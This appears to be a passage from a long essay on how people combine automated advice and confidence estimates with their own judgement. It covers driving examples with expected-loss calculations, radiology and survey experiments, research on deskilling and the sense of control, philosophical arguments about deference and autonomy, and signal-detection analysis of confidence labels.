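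In the driving example, looking at the situation stops being worthwhile if the driver overrides correct advice too often. Suppose she still notices a warning sign on half the trips where the advice is wrong, but she is nervous and also takes over on 30% of the trips where it is right. At 90% confidence, her average loss per trip is 0.20 from the failures she misses plus 0.27 from needless manual driving, or 0.47. If she followed the advice without looking, it would be 0.40. She would break even if she took over needlessly on about 22% of the trips where the advice is right, compared with 5% for the driver in the original example.

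#### The radiology experiment

People also make mistakes when they combine a machine's probability with their own. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The AI used only the X-ray, so radiologists who saw the history had information the AI lacked. The researchers scored each assessment against the combined opinion of five experienced specialists, because most of the conditions being assessed have no definitive test.

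Seeing the patient's history reduced the radiologists' average error by 4.0%. Seeing the AI's predictions did not significantly reduce it, although the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists and they moved their estimates towards its predictions. With the predictions, radiologists did better when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and worse when it was uncertain, and these effects offset each other in the average.

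Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two errors. In the model that best fits the data, the radiologists gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of full weight. They also treated it as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray, which is the same kind of mistake as counting the spray twice. For instance, when the AI put the probability of a condition between 20% and 60%, radiologists tended to raise their own estimates, whereas correct reasoning would have lowered them on average.

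The experiment supports both sides of the argument. The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. A statistical combination of its predictions and the radiologists' unaided judgements would have been more accurate than 86% of them, so the radiologists knew something the AI didn't, but they couldn't combine it with the AI's predictions. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that unless people can learn to avoid these errors, most cases should go either to a radiologist or to the AI, and few to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction.

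In a simpler experiment, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (*Learning from an Unknown DGP*, 2026) showed 377 people photographs of faces and asked how likely each person was to be over 21. The participants then saw an AI's verdict, "more likely over 21" or "more likely under 21", and could revise their answers. They changed their answers most when the AI contradicted something they had been almost sure of, even in the group that had been told how accurate the AI was. Under the standard formula, evidence of a given strength should instead move an undecided person further than one who is nearly certain. For example, if a verdict of "over 21" is three times as likely for people who are over 21 as for people who are not, it should move a belief of 50% to 75%, but a belief of 5% only to about 14%.

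The AI in this experiment gave no confidence value, and Kovach and colleagues point out that there is no single correct answer when people don't know how the advice was produced. Still, the pattern is worrying for the broken-leg case, because the person who is almost certain of what she has seen has the private information that matters most, and she may also change her judgement the most when the AI disagrees.

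#### What happens across many experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with an AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. Whether the AI displayed its confidence made no significant difference.

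The average depends heavily on who was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with three tasks from one study, two of which show the contrast clearly:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
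| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The researchers suggest this is because people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. People who were barely better than chance at spotting fake reviews had little basis for deciding when to overrule the AI.

In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), the same researchers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. Only 171 of the 1,955 results also measured the AI on its own, and in those, people with AI did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.35 standard deviations. Results were better when people and the AI handled different parts of a task, although this correlation may have other causes. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage,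 so the exact figures need more verification than usual. But the pattern is the same as in the earlier analysis, which covered almost entirely different papers.

These averages are strong evidence against the idea that adding a person always helps, but weaker evidence about broken legs, because neither analysis reports separate results for tasks where people had information that the AI lacked. The case for looking depends on people having such information. Researchers varied that information in the radiology experiment, and it helped.

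### Should people simply defer to a better judge?

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued for deference on principle in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He was writing about authorities such as governments, but his argument also applies to machines. Raz held that an authority is legitimate for a person if she is likely to act better on the reasons that apply to her by following its directives than by trying to follow those reasons directly. If so, she should let its directive replace the reasons the authority was supposed to assess, rather than weigh it alongside them. Linda Zagzebski later extended this view from actions to beliefs.

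Raz's argument for replacing one's own judgement, instead of weighing it against advice, is partly arithmetical. Suppose a car's advice is better than its driver's judgement across some range of trips, and she gives that advice extra weight without treating it as final. She will still sometimes overrule it. Unless she has special insight into the trips where she does, the car's advice will on average be better there too, so she can expect to do worse each time she overrules it. She would do best to follow the advice every time. The 2024 meta-analysis fits this argument rather well, since people who performed worse than the AI lowered the joint result below what the AI achieved alone.

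Philosophers who defend a total-evidence view reject the last step, because they think a person should base her judgement on everything she knows, including what the expert has told her. Jennifer Lackey, for example, argues for treating experts as advisers whose word is evidence to be weighed, partly because someone who has set her own reasons aside has no way to notice that the expert is badly wrong. The statistician I. J. Good also published a mathematical argument in 1967 that free information can never make a person's decisions worse on average if she updates her beliefs correctly. The saving of 0.155 in the driving example is an instance of this.

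But Good's result applies only to people who update correctly. Neither the radiologists nor the nervous driver did, and the driver would have done better to follow Raz. So the disagreement is partly about facts. How often the car is wrong on the trips where the driver overrules it matters more than which of them is the better judge overall. With the original costs, she does better by overruling it if it is wrong on more than 20% of those trips, even if it is right far more often than she is across all trips. In the worked example, it was wrong on 53% of the trips where she overruled it.

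Raz's own theory also leaves people room to look at the situation while deferring to an authority. The directive replaces only the reasons that the authority was meant to consider, and a car's directions cannot reflect a closed road that is missing from its data. Raz also distinguished clear mistakes from large ones, and a person can defer to an authority while still rejecting its clear mistakes. If someone adds up a long column in which exactly one number has a decimal fraction and gets a whole number, anyone can see that the sum is wrong without redoing it. An error of several thousand may be impossible to find without checking every line.

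This suggests that a driver might check for things that would clearly make the advice wrong and that the car probably has no data on, such as a closed road or a flooded underpass. She has much less reason to re-estimate the risk of the whole trip from the traffic and weather, because the car's estimate already includes those and is probably better than hers. Someone can likewise notice the broken leg without redoing the formula's calculation.

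### What happens to people who stop looking

Deferring to the advice may also weaken the driver's ability to recognise trouble, because she gets less practice. A calculation for a single trip leaves this out, but her glance is useful only because she has that ability. If she came to notice warning signs on only 30% of the trips where the advice is wrong, instead of 50%, the saving from looking when confidence is 90% would fall from 0.155 to 0.075. She would then have less reason to look and would get even less practice.

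The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, where doctors search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues at several medical centres. After several months of routine work with an AI, doctors found adenomas in a significantly smaller share of the examinations they did without it. The study was observational, so something else that changed over those months could have caused the decline.

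Margondai and colleagues add evidence from other activities. People who had relied more on satellite navigation had poorer spatial memory when they had to find their own way, and a three-year follow-up found a similar relationship over time. In an experiment on essay writing, people who had used a language model remembered less of their own text and continued to do worse when they later wrote without it. Several of these findings are correlations or come from papers that had not been peer reviewed. Margondai and colleagues call the pattern "convergent rather than conclusive".

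People usually relearn a lost skill faster than they first learned it, but that is little help to a driver who has to take over within seconds, or to a doctor whose AI fails in the middle of an examination. Losing the skill matters much less where people will never have to take over.

If the decline is real, it can be worth looking on some trips where the calculation gives a saving of zero, to stay in practice. People can also practise outside live decisions. A hospital could schedule regular sessions without the AI, and a driver could take the wheel on quiet roads where a mistake would do little harm. Someone who deferred on most trips and practised on others would keep much of the benefit of the better judge and still be able to recognise a clear mistake.

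## Do people look in order to keep a sense of control?

A driver who wants to see the road when the car is 90% confident may have a practical reason, since she might spot something the car has missed. Van der Waa and colleagues suggested a psychological reason, that people look to keep a sense of control and autonomy. If that is right, automated advice must weaken the sense of control, people must mind the loss, and looking must restore some of the feeling. Psychologists have measured how automation affects the sense of control, and economists have measured what people will give up to decide for themselves. It is much less clear whether looking restores the feeling, because these experiments did not let people choose to look.

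### How automation changes the feeling

Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, asked 13 people from a French aerospace laboratory, none with particular expertise in flying, to supervise a simulated aircraft. In one block of nine trials, when another aircraft appeared on the flight path, the participant had to choose a new heading, dial it in and press a button to engage it. In another block the computer chose the heading. In a third it also dialled the heading in, and the participant only pressed the button. In the fully automatic block the participant just watched.

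After each block, participants rated how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre, from 0 to 3. The ratings fell with each increase in automation, unsurprisingly, since participants were doing less each time. Zanatto, Chattington and Noyes also found a gradual loss of this feeling across three levels of automation.

Other experiments found that help from a computer can raise people's sense of control. Wen, Yamashita and Asama (2015), in *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action*, had 17 students steer a moving dot into a square with the arrow keys. The dot responded after 0.1, 0.4 or 0.7 seconds, and the longer delays made steering hard. On half the trials, without the students knowing, the computer helped by ignoring any command that would have turned the dot away from the square once it was heading roughly the right way. At the two longer delays, the students finished faster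 with this help and rated their control higher, even though the computer was ignoring some of their commands. At 0.1 seconds, the help affected neither their speed nor their ratings.

The students had less actual control but felt more in control, probably because they took success as a sign that they were in charge. Knowing about the help may not change this feeling. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* (Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian, 2022) describes a similar experiment in which participants still felt more in control when they knew that the computer had improved their results.

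People seem to keep a sense of control only up to a certain level of assistance. In a 2021 experiment by Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada, felt control rose with low and medium levels of assistance but fell once the computer did more than about 90% of the work, even though performance kept improving. The limit can come much earlier. The review *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions* reports a mouse-pointing experiment in which people kept a sense of control with mild assistance but lost much of it with medium assistance.

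This fits poorly with the idea that people look to win back lost control. A car that only advises leaves the decision to the driver, who may not have lost much control. In the flight experiment, by contrast, even the mildest automation took away the choice of heading.

People who have lost control don't reliably look more. Pagliari and colleagues link driving assistance to drivers disengaging. They cite a study in which reminders got people to hold the wheel and watch the road, but some still failed to stop the car from hitting an obstacle. They also cite evidence that people monitor events they control more closely than other events. So drivers could be watching the road because they feel in control of the car, rather than to keep a sense of control.

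The closest evidence that seeing more can restore a sense of control comes from two experiments by Le Goff, Rey and colleagues, in *Agency modulates interactions with automation technologies*. They told people supervising an automated system what it was about to do next. According to Pagliari and colleagues, these messages increased both people's sense of control and their acceptance of the system. But the messages described the system's plans, not the road, which is what a driver learns about by looking out of the windscreen.

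### Two experiments with confidence estimates

In *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control and acceptability* (2023), Vantrepotte, Chambon and Berberian tested whether a confidence estimate affects the feeling of control. They built on an experiment their group had published in *Leveraging human agency to improve confidence and acceptability in human-machine interactions* (2022).

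In the 2022 experiment, people had to avoid an obstacle by going left or right. Sometimes they chose the direction and sometimes the system imposed it, and the system either showed or did not show its confidence. People felt more in control when the system showed its confidence, and also when it imposed the choice. In both cases, they performed better and were more confident in their decisions. Vantrepotte and colleagues also asked how much control people had exerted, meaning how much effort they had put in. They report that people said they exerted less when the system showed its confidence, even though they felt more in control.

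For the 2023 experiment, the researchers recruited 40 people and analysed the data of 34. They left out six whose estimates of time bore almost no relation to the real intervals. Each person completed 432 trials over two days, and a trial went like this:

1. A message announced "You choose" or "The system chooses".
2. A field of moving dots appeared for 0.8 seconds. Some of the dots moved together to the left or right, and the task was to avoid them.
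3. The participant pressed the left or right arrow key. If the system was choosing, it had already marked an arrow and the participant had to press that one. On half of all trials the screen also showed the system's confidence in each direction.
4. After a short delay, a sound played. The participant judged the delay as 250, 750 or 1,250 milliseconds.
5. The participant rated how likely the choice was to be right and, if the system had made it, how far she agreed. Then she learned whether it was right.

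The system had three versions. On average, one was worse at the task than the participants, one was about as good, and one was better.

#### From a time estimate to a score

The question about the sound measures felt control indirectly. When people act voluntarily and something happens as a result, the action and its result tend to seem closer together in time than they were. Psychologists call this temporal binding, or intentional binding, and many use it as a sign of the sense of agency. One advantage is that participants don't know what the question is for. Berberian and colleagues had also used it, alongside their ratings.

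The score is the estimated interval minus the real one. If the sound comes 750 milliseconds after the key press and the participant answers 250, the score is −500. A more negative average over many trials means stronger binding, which researchers interpret as a stronger sense of control.

The 2023 paper gives average scores for trials without a confidence estimate, and for all the trials on which the person or the system chose. The scores for trials with a confidence estimate follow by arithmetic, if each average covers equal numbers of trials with and without one:

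| | Person chooses | System chooses |
|---|---|---|
| No confidence shown | −121 | −156 |
| Confidence shown | about −153 | about −147 |

Taken at face value, the top row means people felt more in control when the system chose for them than when they chose for themselves. The difference was statistically significant. When the screen showed the system's confidence, their sense of control did not differ significantly between the two cases.

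The 2023 figures don't support the idea that a confidence estimate makes people feel in control of a choice they don't have. Binding was slightly weaker with a confidence estimate than without one when the system chose, and stronger when people chose for themselves. The 2023 paper's abstract reports a greater sense of agency with the system that showed its confidence, but its results section lists no significant overall effect of showing confidence on binding. The 2022 experiment did find an overall effect, though its abstract doesn't separate the imposed choices from the free ones.

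#### A reliable system and a weak sense of control

The system's reliability also affected the score, but only when the system showed its confidence. On those trials, the average score was −184 with the least reliable system and −121 with the most reliable one. Vantrepotte and colleagues think that people put more effort into the task when the help is poor, and that they use the confidence estimate to judge when effort is needed. If so, the score reflects effort at least as much as any feeling of being in charge.

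Van der Waa and colleagues had in mind a reliable system that displays its confidence, and in this study binding was weak with that kind of system. People still liked the most reliable system best. Averaged over trials with and without a confidence estimate, it scored 74 for satisfaction, and the least reliable one scored 39. Satisfaction was also about 4 points higher when the system showed its confidence. This is the opposite of what we would expect if weak binding means a weak sense of control and people dislike that. They seem to have cared more about good advice than about whatever the time estimates were measuring.

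### Does the time estimate measure felt control?

Binding may not measure felt control. The best evidence that it does comes from the flight simulator, where participants' ratings of control fell as their estimates of the delay grew. The average correlation within each person was −0.84. But each correlation rested on only four points, one for each level of automation, and any two quantities that change steadily as automation increases will correlate strongly. In the fully automatic block, participants also had no button press to time from. They judged the delay from a light and a sound, so the task changed along with their control.

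When researchers remove such differences, binding often stops tracking control. *Intentional Binding Without Intentional Action* describes a virtual-reality experiment that matched what people perceived with and without an intentional action, and found binding equally strong in both. *Intentional Binding Merely A Procedural Confound* reports two experiments. In the first, conditions with and without control also differed in whether people saw an action and a change on the screen, and the usual binding effect appeared. The second kept the action and the change the same in both conditions. People still said they felt responsible in only one, but binding no longer differed. A 2024 paper states its conclusion in its title, *No evidence in favor of the existence of "intentional" binding*.

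Mahdinia, Lindor and colleagues (2024), in *Sense of Agency*, suggest that if binding doesn't come from the sense of control, it may come from the belief that one event caused the other, or from the way people remember intervals. Felt control may still contribute under either explanation. The effect is also unreliable in individuals. *Intentional binding*, a conference talk, covered two datasets in which the group averages came out as expected. But 15 of 35 people in one dataset and 11 of 20 in the other had average scores in the wrong direction for either the action or its outcome.

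The 2023 experiment avoids the worst of these problems because participants pressed a key on every trial. But the trials with a confidence estimate gave people extra numbers to read, which could affect how they judge time. The strange result that people felt more in control when the system chose also conflicts with an experiment by Barlas and Obhi, described by Pagliari and colleagues, in which felt control rose with the number of options. The 2023 experiment also has no direct ratings of control that could settle the matter. Vantrepotte and colleagues left them out on purpose, because saying that they felt in control might have led people to rate the system more favourably.

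The steering experiment is therefore better evidence that people's sense of control can differ from their actual control. The students rated their control directly, and the researchers knew which commands the computer had ignored. A manufacturer whose customers say they feel in control has learned very little about whether they can change what the car does. To find out, it would have to give customers wrong advice in a simulator and count how many stop the car in time.

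Pagliari and colleagues point out that illusions of control are common when people work with machines. They think that creating one on purpose raises obvious ethical questions, which designers must weigh against benefits such as keeping an operator attentive. The trade looks poor if a driver stays attentive because she believes her steering matters while the car ignores it, since she would find out in an emergency.

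### What people give up to decide for themselves

People may value control itself, apart from the feeling of having it. In *The Control Premium*, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) had participants choose between betting that they would answer a quiz question correctly and betting that a partner would answer one correctly. They separately asked participants how likely they thought each outcome was. Based on those estimates, participants would have bet on themselves in about 56% of decisions if they had wanted only to earn the most money, but they did so in about 65%. On average, they gave up between 8% and 15% of their expected earnings to keep control of the outcome.

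Asking participants about their beliefs was necessary because overconfidence could otherwise have explained the result. But betting on oneself also brings the pleasure of having been right, and the alternative here was betting on another person. Someone who refuses to bet on a stranger's general knowledge might still be willing to let a car choose its lane.

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) asked participants to forecast how well students had done on a standardised test. Participants chose whether their pay would depend on their own forecasts or on those of a statistical model, which was imperfect but generally better. About a third chose the model when they had to take its forecasts as they were, and about three quarters did when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 points. In a second study, it made little difference whether the limit was 10,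 5 or 2 points, which suggests that people wanted some say in the result but cared little how much.

Faas, Bergs and colleagues (2024), in *Give Me a Choice*, found a similar pattern when an AI took options away. They analysed data from 274 people who watched ten videos of a simulated delivery drone. Towards the end of each video, the drone ran into a problem, such as a low battery or strong wind, and the participant had seven seconds to choose what it should do. The screen listed six actions. Depending on the group, the AI left all six available or greyed out all but four, two or one. In the first nine videos, one action would save the drone and the AI never greyed it out, so people with a single option could fail only by not clicking.

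People with one option made better and faster decisions. They also felt less autonomous than any other group and found the work less meaningful than the groups with two or six options did. Both differences grew over the session. Feelings of autonomy did not differ significantly between people with two options and people with six, which fits the finding that people want some say but care less about how much.

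Participants with only one button to press were almost certain to report less autonomy, because for one of the two autonomy questions they rated how far the limited options kept them from deciding for themselves. The loss of meaning is more informative because the questions about meaning did not mention options. The groups did not differ in how much they enjoyed the task.

Among people who had a choice, each extra point of felt autonomy on a seven-point scale went with about 5 percentage points more correct decisions. Faas and colleagues see this as a reason to take autonomy seriously in design. But participants learned after every video whether they had saved the drone, so success may have made them feel autonomous, much as it made the students feel in control of the dot.

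Faas and colleagues also describe loan officers at a bank who had to enter applicants' details into an AI system and pass on its decisions. According to Strich and colleagues, who studied them, some began to alter the details so that the system would reach the decision they wanted. The officers who did this took back actual control at some risk to themselves, so a feeling of control would not have been enough for them.

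However, none of these people asked for a better view of the situation. If a small say is enough to satisfy the wish for control, a driver who can reject the car's advice with one tap already has that say, and her wish for control gives her no further reason to look at the road.

### Having to answer for the decision

The loan officers may also have had a motive that involves neither information nor control, because they had to face the applicants. Someone who must justify a decision to another person has reason to know the case, even if she fully expects the system to be right. If a tanker drifts into an oil rig, an officer who can describe the wind and the current at the time can give an inquiry a much better answer than "The display showed 90%."

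Some experimental evidence supports this. In *Accountability and automation bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) told some participants in a simulated flight task that they would have to account for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. These participants were less likely to miss events that the automated aid had failed to report, and less likely to follow a wrong instruction that other instruments contradicted.

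Accountability can also discourage people from looking. If a hospital excuses any doctor who followed the system but investigates those who overruled it, a doctor is safer not knowing about details that would make her doubt the advice. The effect of accountability depends largely on whether people have to defend how they decided or only show that they complied.

The interviews with clinicians fit all of these explanations equally well. A doctor who insists on seeing the patient and being able to override the AI may want facts that the AI lacks, want the decision to be hers, or be thinking of what she would tell the family.

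### An experiment that could separate the explanations

To tell these motives apart, researchers would need situations in which only some of them give a person a reason to look. Suppose participants in a driving simulation see the car's advice with a calibrated confidence estimate, and can pay a few pence for a short view of the road ahead. The researchers vary whether the view can show anything the car hasn't already taken into account, and whether the participant can still reject the advice. Some participants know they will have to explain each trip to an interviewer afterwards.

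| What the participant is offered | If people look for information | If people look to feel in control | If people look because they are accountable |
|---|---|---|---|
| A view that may show something new, with the decision still open | They look when a warning sign could change their decision | They look, even at very high confidence | They look if they will have to explain |
| A view of only what the car has already used, with the decision still open | They don't look | They look | They look if they will have to explain |
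| A view that may show something new, after the decision is fixed | They don't look | They may still look | They look if they will have to explain |

The most revealing offer is a view of the decision that comes too late to change it. The view can't help anyone decide, so a person who pays for it must want something else. This offer would also help clarify what "control" means in the original suggestion. Someone who wants actual control gains nothing from watching a decision she can't alter, but someone who wants the feeling of control might still watch, because following events closely could make her feel involved in them.

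Curiosity would confound the result, because people often want to see how things turn out. A fair comparison would therefore include an equally interesting view of somebody else's trip. The researchers should ask participants to rate how much control they feel before and after each look, instead of relying on time estimates. They should also check that participants believe what they have heard about the view, because someone who suspects it contains new information has an ordinary reason to buy it.

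The price allows a more exact test, similar to the quiz experiment. In the earlier example of lorries throwing up spray, looking was worth 0.155 units per trip at 90% confidence and nothing at 99%. If participants face the same odds and know them, anyone who pays 0.2 units for a look at 90% is paying at least 0.045 for something besides information, and anyone who pays for a look at 99% is paying the whole price for something else. Participants who don't know the odds would first have to state their own beliefs, as participants did in the quiz experiment.

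Such a study would have to be much larger than the original survey of 40 people. Researchers would need roughly 140 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 35% in the share of people who look. They would probably find a mixture of reasons, since the same person can want to check for spray, dislike taking orders from a screen and worry about her insurance.

### Can a person rely on a system autonomously?

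Even if people look in order to feel in control, the feeling would not make their decisions autonomous. A person can feel fully in charge while acting on a habit she has never examined and might not endorse. Somebody who doesn't look at all may still be acting autonomously.

Some philosophers hold that people give up autonomy when they defer to someone else's judgement. Kant complained in 1784 about people who rely on a book instead of their own understanding and let a doctor decide their diet. Robert Paul Wolff argued in *In Defense of Anarchism* (1970) that an autonomous person may do what somebody else tells him, but not because he has been told. By that standard, a driver who switches on self-driving mode just because the display shows 90% confidence has given up some of her autonomy, even if the display is right.

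The standard seems too strict, since it also counts against anyone who takes an antibiotic on a doctor's word. Patients rarely judge the chemistry, but they can have good reasons of their own for relying on the doctor. A driver can likewise judge whether to rely on the car's advice in general, without judging each trip. She might know how the car has performed on roads like hers, consider how bad a failure would be for her, and choose a confidence level above which she will follow the advice. On later trips, she acts on her own reasons without going through them again.

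Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) argue in *Autonomy by Design* that decision support can erode both components of a person's autonomy within a particular field of skill, such as a doctor's autonomy in diagnosis. The first component is skilled competence. The second is forming her values authentically, so that the standards by which she judges a good result are really hers.

People are less competent when they have no reliable sign that the system is failing. A doctor who can't tell the AI's good advice from its bad advice may get excellent results for years, but not because she is skilled at knowing when to use it. Buijsman and colleagues therefore want systems to include "defeater mechanisms". In epistemology, a defeater is something that removes a person's justification for a belief. For example, seeing that a clock's second hand has stopped removes your justification for believing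 the time it shows. A confidence estimate can act as a defeater if it drops when the advice is likely to be wrong, but an estimate that stays at 75% in every case can't, even if it is well calibrated.

The threat to values is harder to notice. Suppose a manufacturer adds a green light that comes on at 90% confidence. A threshold of 90% makes sense for someone who thinks a failure is nine times as bad as an unnecessary stretch of manual driving. The driver with a child in the back seat thought it was a hundred times as bad, which put her threshold at about 99%. If she follows the green light for a year, she may come to regard 90% as safe enough without ever deciding that a failure matters less to her. She would still look at the road as often as she liked and might feel entirely in control. Letting her choose the threshold herself would do more for her autonomy than giving her a better view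 of the road.

Buijsman and colleagues also recommend that designers specify which part of the task belongs to the system and which to the person, and that they help people reflect on how they work with it. Informed reliance can be autonomous under these conditions, but they are hard to meet. Few drivers have the hundreds of trips needed to check a car's calibration, so most would have to trust a regulator or an independent tester. They would still be relying on someone else's judgement, but people already do this with medicines and lifts, and a tester who publishes failures as well as successes gives them a basis for that trust.

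It is more open to dispute whether a person has to keep exercising the ability to notice failures or only needs to have it. A driver who can recognise a dangerous road but hasn't looked at one for months may soon lose that ability. Her original decision also applied to a particular system. If the manufacturer installs new software overnight, the record that justified her reliance is for the old version, and she would have to reconsider whether she agrees to the arrangement.

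## Does a confidence value help people judge, or does it stop them looking?

A driver who sees that her car is 90% confident could use the number to decide when to check the road, or she could rely on it and stop checking. Asking people how much they trust a system doesn't show which they do. Researchers also need to record when people follow the advice, whether their decisions improve and, ideally, where they look. Few studies do all of this. Abramson, Sora-Cardenas and colleagues (2026), in *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, reviewed 33 studies published between January 2023 and June 2025. Of these, 24 measured trust only through self-reports, three examined how an AI expresses confidence, and one examined perceived control.

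### Reliance can improve without better decisions

McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, studied pilots who used a neural network to help them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Some pilots saw a graph of the system's confidence, updated from case to case, while others knew only its overall reliability. The pilots with the graph were less likely to follow wrong advice and made more accurate decisions.

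But a common strategy among them was to reject all low-confidence advice, even though some of it was right. A pilot who does this has stopped obeying the system, but she may not be checking her instruments either, because she can apply her new rule without looking at them.

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) measured reliance and accuracy separately in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*. They recruited 72 people online to predict whether individuals in a 1994 US census dataset earned more than $50,000 a year. Each profile listed eight attributes, such as age, occupation and marital status, and showed how many in ten people with each attribute earned more than $50,000. After 20 practice profiles, each participant judged 40 more, earning 5 cents for a right answer and losing 2 cents for a wrong one. Participants made their own prediction first and then chose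 whether to keep it or use the AI's.

Half the participants also saw the AI's confidence, phrased as the number of times out of ten that it was right about similar people. The values were well calibrated. The researchers chose eight profiles from each of five confidence bands between 50% and 100%, so participants saw plenty of doubtful cases.

As intended, people who saw the AI's confidence used its answer more often, mainly when the confidence was above 80%, whereas people who didn't see it relied on the AI about equally at every confidence level. The same pattern appeared among participants who had to choose whether to hand the decision to the AI without seeing its prediction.

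Their final answers were no more accurate, however. On their own, participants were right 65% of the time, compared with 75% for the AI, and they were less accurate than the AI at every level of confidence. Participants who rejected the AI's advice because its confidence was low relied instead on their own judgement, which was no better. They did follow the AI when its confidence was high, but they usually agreed with it already.

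For half of the participants, the AI did not use marital status, the most important of the eight attributes, and the researchers told them so. These participants did not rely on the AI any less, and they gained no significant benefit from having this extra information. Marital status was useful on its own but added little to the other attributes, presumably because they carried much of the same information. Without it, the AI's accuracy on test data was 83% instead of 84%. This makes the result weak evidence about a driver who can see that the road ahead is closed. Each of the eight combinations of conditions also had only nine participants, so the researchers could have missed a modest benefit.

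### Confidence and transparency compared

Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, compared confidence labels with transparency in a much larger experiment. They had 131 undergraduates each manage 200 missions with uninhabited vehicles (drones and their land and water equivalents). On each mission, the student had up to 25 seconds to choose between two vehicles. The better one depended on how soon each would arrive, how easily others could spot it and how much fuel it would burn. The weight of each factor varied between missions, and conditions such as rain could change a vehicle's scores.

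A decision support system did the same calculation and recommended a vehicle. It was right on 75% of missions. On the rest, it overlooked a relevant condition or miscalculated its effect, so a student who redid the calculation could find the error. After each mission, students learned whether they and the system had been right.

Sixty-seven of the students saw a label on every recommendation, either "highly confident" or "somewhat confident". The researchers explained beforehand that these meant 90% and 60%, and made the labels accurate. In each block of 100 missions, 45 of the 50 highly confident recommendations were right, as were 30 of the 50 somewhat confident ones. The other 64 students saw no labels.

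Each student did one block with low transparency and one with high transparency. With low transparency, the display showed how much weight the system gave to each quality. With high transparency, it also showed which vehicle the system rated better on each quality, which conditions it had taken into account and how much it had added or subtracted for each condition. Students could see the map, the vehicles' scores and the conditions in both blocks, so the extra transparency only told them more about how the system had used that information.

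#### Sensitivity and bias

A student who catches more wrong advice may have become better at recognising it, or she may just be rejecting more advice, right or wrong. Signal detection theory separates these changes. The theory assumes that each student forms an impression of how good the recommended vehicle looks. Right recommendations tend to look better than wrong ones, but the two ranges overlap. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the averages of the two ranges, measured in standard deviations. A student with a sensitivity of zero can't tell right advice from wrong. Bias, written c, describes how good a recommendation has to look before she accepts it, and a negative value means she is inclined to agree.

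If H is the share of right recommendations that she accepts and F is the share of wrong ones that she accepts, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)],

where z turns a share into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A student who accepts 84% of right recommendations and 16% of wrong ones has a sensitivity of 2 and no bias. If she becomes more agreeable and accepts 93% of the right ones and 31% of the wrong ones, her sensitivity is still about 2, but her bias is now −0.5.

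The students' average results were:

| Transparency | Confidence labels | Accepted right advice | Caught wrong advice | Sensitivity | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | No | 85% | 72% | 1.79 | −0.23 |
| Low | Yes | 87% | 72% | 1.83 | −0.27 |
| High | No | 91% | 73% | 2.18 | −0.40 |
| High | Yes | 91% | 73% | 2.13 | −0.39 |

Having labels made no significant overall difference to any of these measures. Sensitivity averaged 1.98 with labels and 1.99 without. High transparency raised it from 1.81 to 2.15. Students also reached correct decisions about a second faster with high transparency and reported a lower workload. (One summary in the paper appears to print the acceptance rates for low and high transparency the wrong way round, but the detailed figures and the text agree.)

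Transparency made students more accurate because they accepted more of the right advice, but it did not help them catch more of the wrong advice. It also made them more inclined to agree in general. Tatasciore and colleagues warn designers about this side effect, citing a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues in which greater transparency made people less able to tell right advice from wrong.

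#### What people did at 90% and 60%

The labels did influence the students who saw them, but the effects at the two levels roughly balanced out:

| Label | Accepted right advice | Caught wrong advice | Sensitivity | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somewhat confident (60%) | 87% | 74% | 1.87 | −0.23 |
| Highly confident (90%) | 91% | 64% | 1.80 | −0.53 |

Students caught wrong advice less often when the system was highly confident, but their sensitivity, meaning their ability to tell right advice from wrong, was not significantly lower. If they had stopped examining the mission and just obeyed the 90% label, their sensitivity would have fallen towards zero. Their correct decisions, which took roughly 10 to 12 seconds, were also only half a second to a second faster than at 60%. So they probably kept looking but wanted stronger evidence before they disagreed. The sensitivity estimate is rough,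 since each student saw only ten wrong recommendations with the 90% label.

Catching less wrong advice at 90% isn't necessarily a mistake. When nine recommendations in ten are right, an apparent error is more likely to be the student's own slip. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the bias that produces the most right answers is

c = −ln(odds that the advice is right) / d′.

Given the students' sensitivity, the best bias is about −0.22 at 60% and −1.22 at 90%. Their bias at 60% was almost exactly the best one, but at 90% they were too reluctant to agree. They got about 88% of the missions at 90% right, and could have got 90% right by following every recommendation without looking.

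The best bias changes if one kind of mistake is worse than the other. If following wrong advice is four times as bad as rejecting right advice, as in the earlier driving example, the best bias at 90% is about −0.45, close to the students' bias. At 60% it is about +0.52, so a driver should be far more suspicious than the students were.

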